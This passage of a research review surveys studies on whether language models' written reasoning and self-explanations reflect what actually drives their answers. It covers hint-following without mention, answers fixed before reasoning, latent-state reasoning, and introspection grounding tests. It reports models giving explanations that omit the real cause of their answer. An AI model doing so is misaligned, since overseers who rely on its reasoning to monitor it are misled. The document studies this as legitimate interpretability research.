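Developers can also try to impose a causal chain in which the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. *CASE* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to give the same answer from the same reasoning when the instruction changes. It also describes blocking answer tokens from attending to the instruction. The block removes the direct attention path, but activations at the reasoning tokens may still contain information about the instruction. Deleting the instruction before the model answers is simpler, and the instruction can then influence the answer only through the words of the reasoning.

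### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Another common test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, researchers often call the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this pattern in three small models. In at least 80 percent of cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention it.

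They then tested whether the hint still influenced the answer through the reasoning, by measuring the hint's direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the model's original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint out and pasted in the reasoning the model had written after seeing it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes larger than the direct effect, even though the analysis used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

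The hint's direct effect on the answer generally dominated when the hint was in the question's metadata, while its indirect effect through the written reasoning dominated when black squares marked the suggested answer and the correct answers to earlier examples. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

This is good evidence that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. But it doesn't show that the reasoning describes what actually determined the model's answer. If the pasted reasoning concludes with the hinted answer, it will raise that answer's probability even if the model selected the answer first and generated the argument afterwards.

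The researchers used another language model to judge which reasoning was silent about the hint, but it caught only 31 percent of the mentions they found by hand. Some of the reasoning labeled silent may therefore have mentioned the hint. Two other tests gave the same findings when the researchers excluded all reasoning that contained the hint's words, and the mediation analysis needs the same check.

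Zaman and Srivastava also argue that reasoning that omits the hint is often merely incomplete, because a model may mention the hint if it gets more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B and below 50 percent for the other two small models. More attempts hardly raised this chance with the other hints. But a 13 percent chance on each attempt is enough to give 90 percent over 16, so a user who sees one answer would still usually see no mention of the hint.

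### The case for latent states

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in a model's internal states and treat the text as a partial view of them. Wang compares this hypothesis with two rivals: that the reasoning happens in the words themselves, and that writing more tokens helps mainly by giving the model more steps of computation. The second rival would explain why meaningless filler tokens keep much of the benefit on some tasks.

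Wang tested the three hypotheses on three models by comparing methods based on internal states, written reasoning or extra computation, at matched computing cost:

| Task | Best method | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum, a revised set of word problems | Internal states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA, with document retrieval that depends on a written plan | Written reasoning | 2.3 |
| MATH problems, with search and checking | Extra computation | 3.4 |
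| HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks | No clear winner | 0.6 |

The interventions are more informative than these small leads. On GSM8K-Platinum, removing the internal state that Wang identified lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and patching the right state into failed attempts raised it by 6.3. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher when the text was corrupted and the state kept than when the state was removed and the text kept. On HotpotQA, the same comparison favored keeping the text, by 1.9 points.

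Wang's conclusion is more modest than the title, since Wang does not claim that latent states always matter most. The pattern also depends partly on how Wang set up the tasks. Written plans were bound to matter on HotpotQA because the retrieval step needed them. The result for word problems is more interesting because nothing in that set-up guaranteed that the internal state would matter most.

Bao and colleagues found that corrupting the written reasoning cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on word problems from 74.2 to 1.8 percent. Wang corrupted the text but preserved the internal state, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by only 2.0 points on a very similar task. Besides using a different model, Wang protected some of the activations computed from the corrupted text, while Bao and colleagues let the text change all of them. Text can affect an answer only through activations, so these apparently conflicting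 results could both come from the same causal chain, in which the words shape an internal state and that state produces the answer.

A model's answer may already be determined before it writes any reasoning. To test this, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on activations at the last token before the reasoning. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering activations along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and usually did so much more often than steering by the same amount along perpendicular directions.

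So the answer depends at least partly on something that exists before the reasoning. This influence may pass through the reasoning, because steering the model also changes the text it writes. Steering the model but giving it the reasoning it wrote without steering would separate this route from a direct one.

Shared internal features also don't show whether written reasoning drives or reports the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder latents active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. Ablating the shared latents lowered the answer's probability far more than ablating random ones. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8 percent more likely than average to have an above-median effect.

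Much of the disagreement about written reasoning comes from measuring different things. A model might read the professor's hint, settle on B, write a plausible argument for B without mentioning the professor, and then answer B because of that argument. Three tests would then give different results, all of them correct. A test for mentions would count the reasoning as unfaithful, mediation analysis would find a large indirect effect, and a probe would predict B before the reasoning began.

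Whether a model uses its written reasoning can depend on the task. GPT-3.5 could often add two numbers without using its written reasoning, but it could rarely solve a word problem that way.

### Causal bypassing in self-reports

A self-explanation, like a verbal confidence rating given after the answer, can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore requires *grounding*, meaning that the internal state must causally influence the report. Under its criteria, the report must also be accurate, the influence must not pass through text the model has already produced, and the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely put the state into words.

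Researchers can test whether a model's self-report is grounded in an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) explains how this test can mislead. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The training may have created both the preference and a stored belief, "I am risk-seeking". In that case, the model would give the same report even if the preference later disappeared.

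This is the common-cause graph M ← A → Y, where A is the training, M is the preference and Y is the report. The training changes the report by a path that bypasses the preference. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the preference without changing the stored belief, or find an intervention that couldn't plausibly produce the right report except through the preference.

Lindsey's main experiment, *concept injection*, is an attempt at the latter. Researchers add a direction that represents some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. If they inject "bread" and the model reports thinking about bread, the injection may simply have made it talk about bread. But a direction for capital letters has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so Morris and Plunkett considered a correct report that an injection had occurred to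 be much stronger evidence. They later added that even this might not avoid the problem. One alternative explanation, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) attributes to Lederman and Mahowald, is that the injection makes the ordinary input text seem unusual, and the model reacts to that.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a design that blocks the most direct bypass. The researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and asked about it only after the injection had stopped. The model had to identify the concept by its number in a freshly shuffled list, so if injecting "bread" only made it more likely to say that word, it wouldn't give the right answer. In Qwen-32B, concept injections had an average effect of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same size. A lingering association with bread could still make the model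 more likely to choose that item, so naming the concept is weaker evidence than noticing the injection.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies some components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and others that influence which position it reports. This helps trace the path from the altered state to the report.

### A standard for self-explanations

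Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks what evidence would show that an explanation draws on the known cause of an answer. The proposed standard separates three properties:

1. The activations during the explanation contain information about the cause.
2. Changing activations at some point in the network changes the explanation.
3. Replacing the representation of the cause with that of a different cause moves the explanation towards what it would have been with the different cause, and does so more than a matched intervention that carries no information about which cause was present.

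Only the third counts as *causal access*. The matched intervention is the main requirement, because almost any disturbance can change what a model writes.

Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt included a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked in a later turn why they had chosen it, the models attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of cases.

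As with unmentioned hints, this silence doesn't show whether the cue influenced the explanation. Eftekharizadeh therefore tried three kinds of internal evidence, each with its own control:

| Apparent evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for much of the cue's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same kind and layer | The effect was too weak to pass the test |
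| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation by 0.194 | Activations from a run with a different cue | These changed it by 0.189 |
| Erasing a direction that represents the cue changes the explanation | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels | In the strongest case, this produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect |

The last control, fitting directions to scrambled labels, is especially useful because it shows how much of the effect comes from the fitting procedure. It resembles Millstein and colleagues' comparison of a real M with artificial by-products. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95 percent of the variance in how activations changed with the cue, and erasing them had a clearly larger effect than erasing random directions that followed the activations' usual pattern of variation. Without the scrambled-label control,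 that comparison would have suggested causal access.

The standard required the control's share of the effect to be reliably below half, and none of the three models met it. In Qwen3-1.7B, there was no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was about 0.01 percent as large as the effect of changing the cue in the prompt, and in Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.28 percent as large.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the intervention replaced the cue's value along the direction instead of erasing it. But the replacement changed the activations about 3 times as much as the scrambled-label control and 12 times as much as the random control. The larger change might explain the larger effect, so Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but does not treat it as clear evidence of causal access.

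The failures do not show that self-explanations lack access to the cause either. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which may not be where the model uses it. The direction experiment also edited only one token position and left the cue in the prompt, so the explanation could still draw on the cue's tokens. And the prompts always asked the model to explain the cued answer, even on questions where it had resisted the cue and chosen a different answer.
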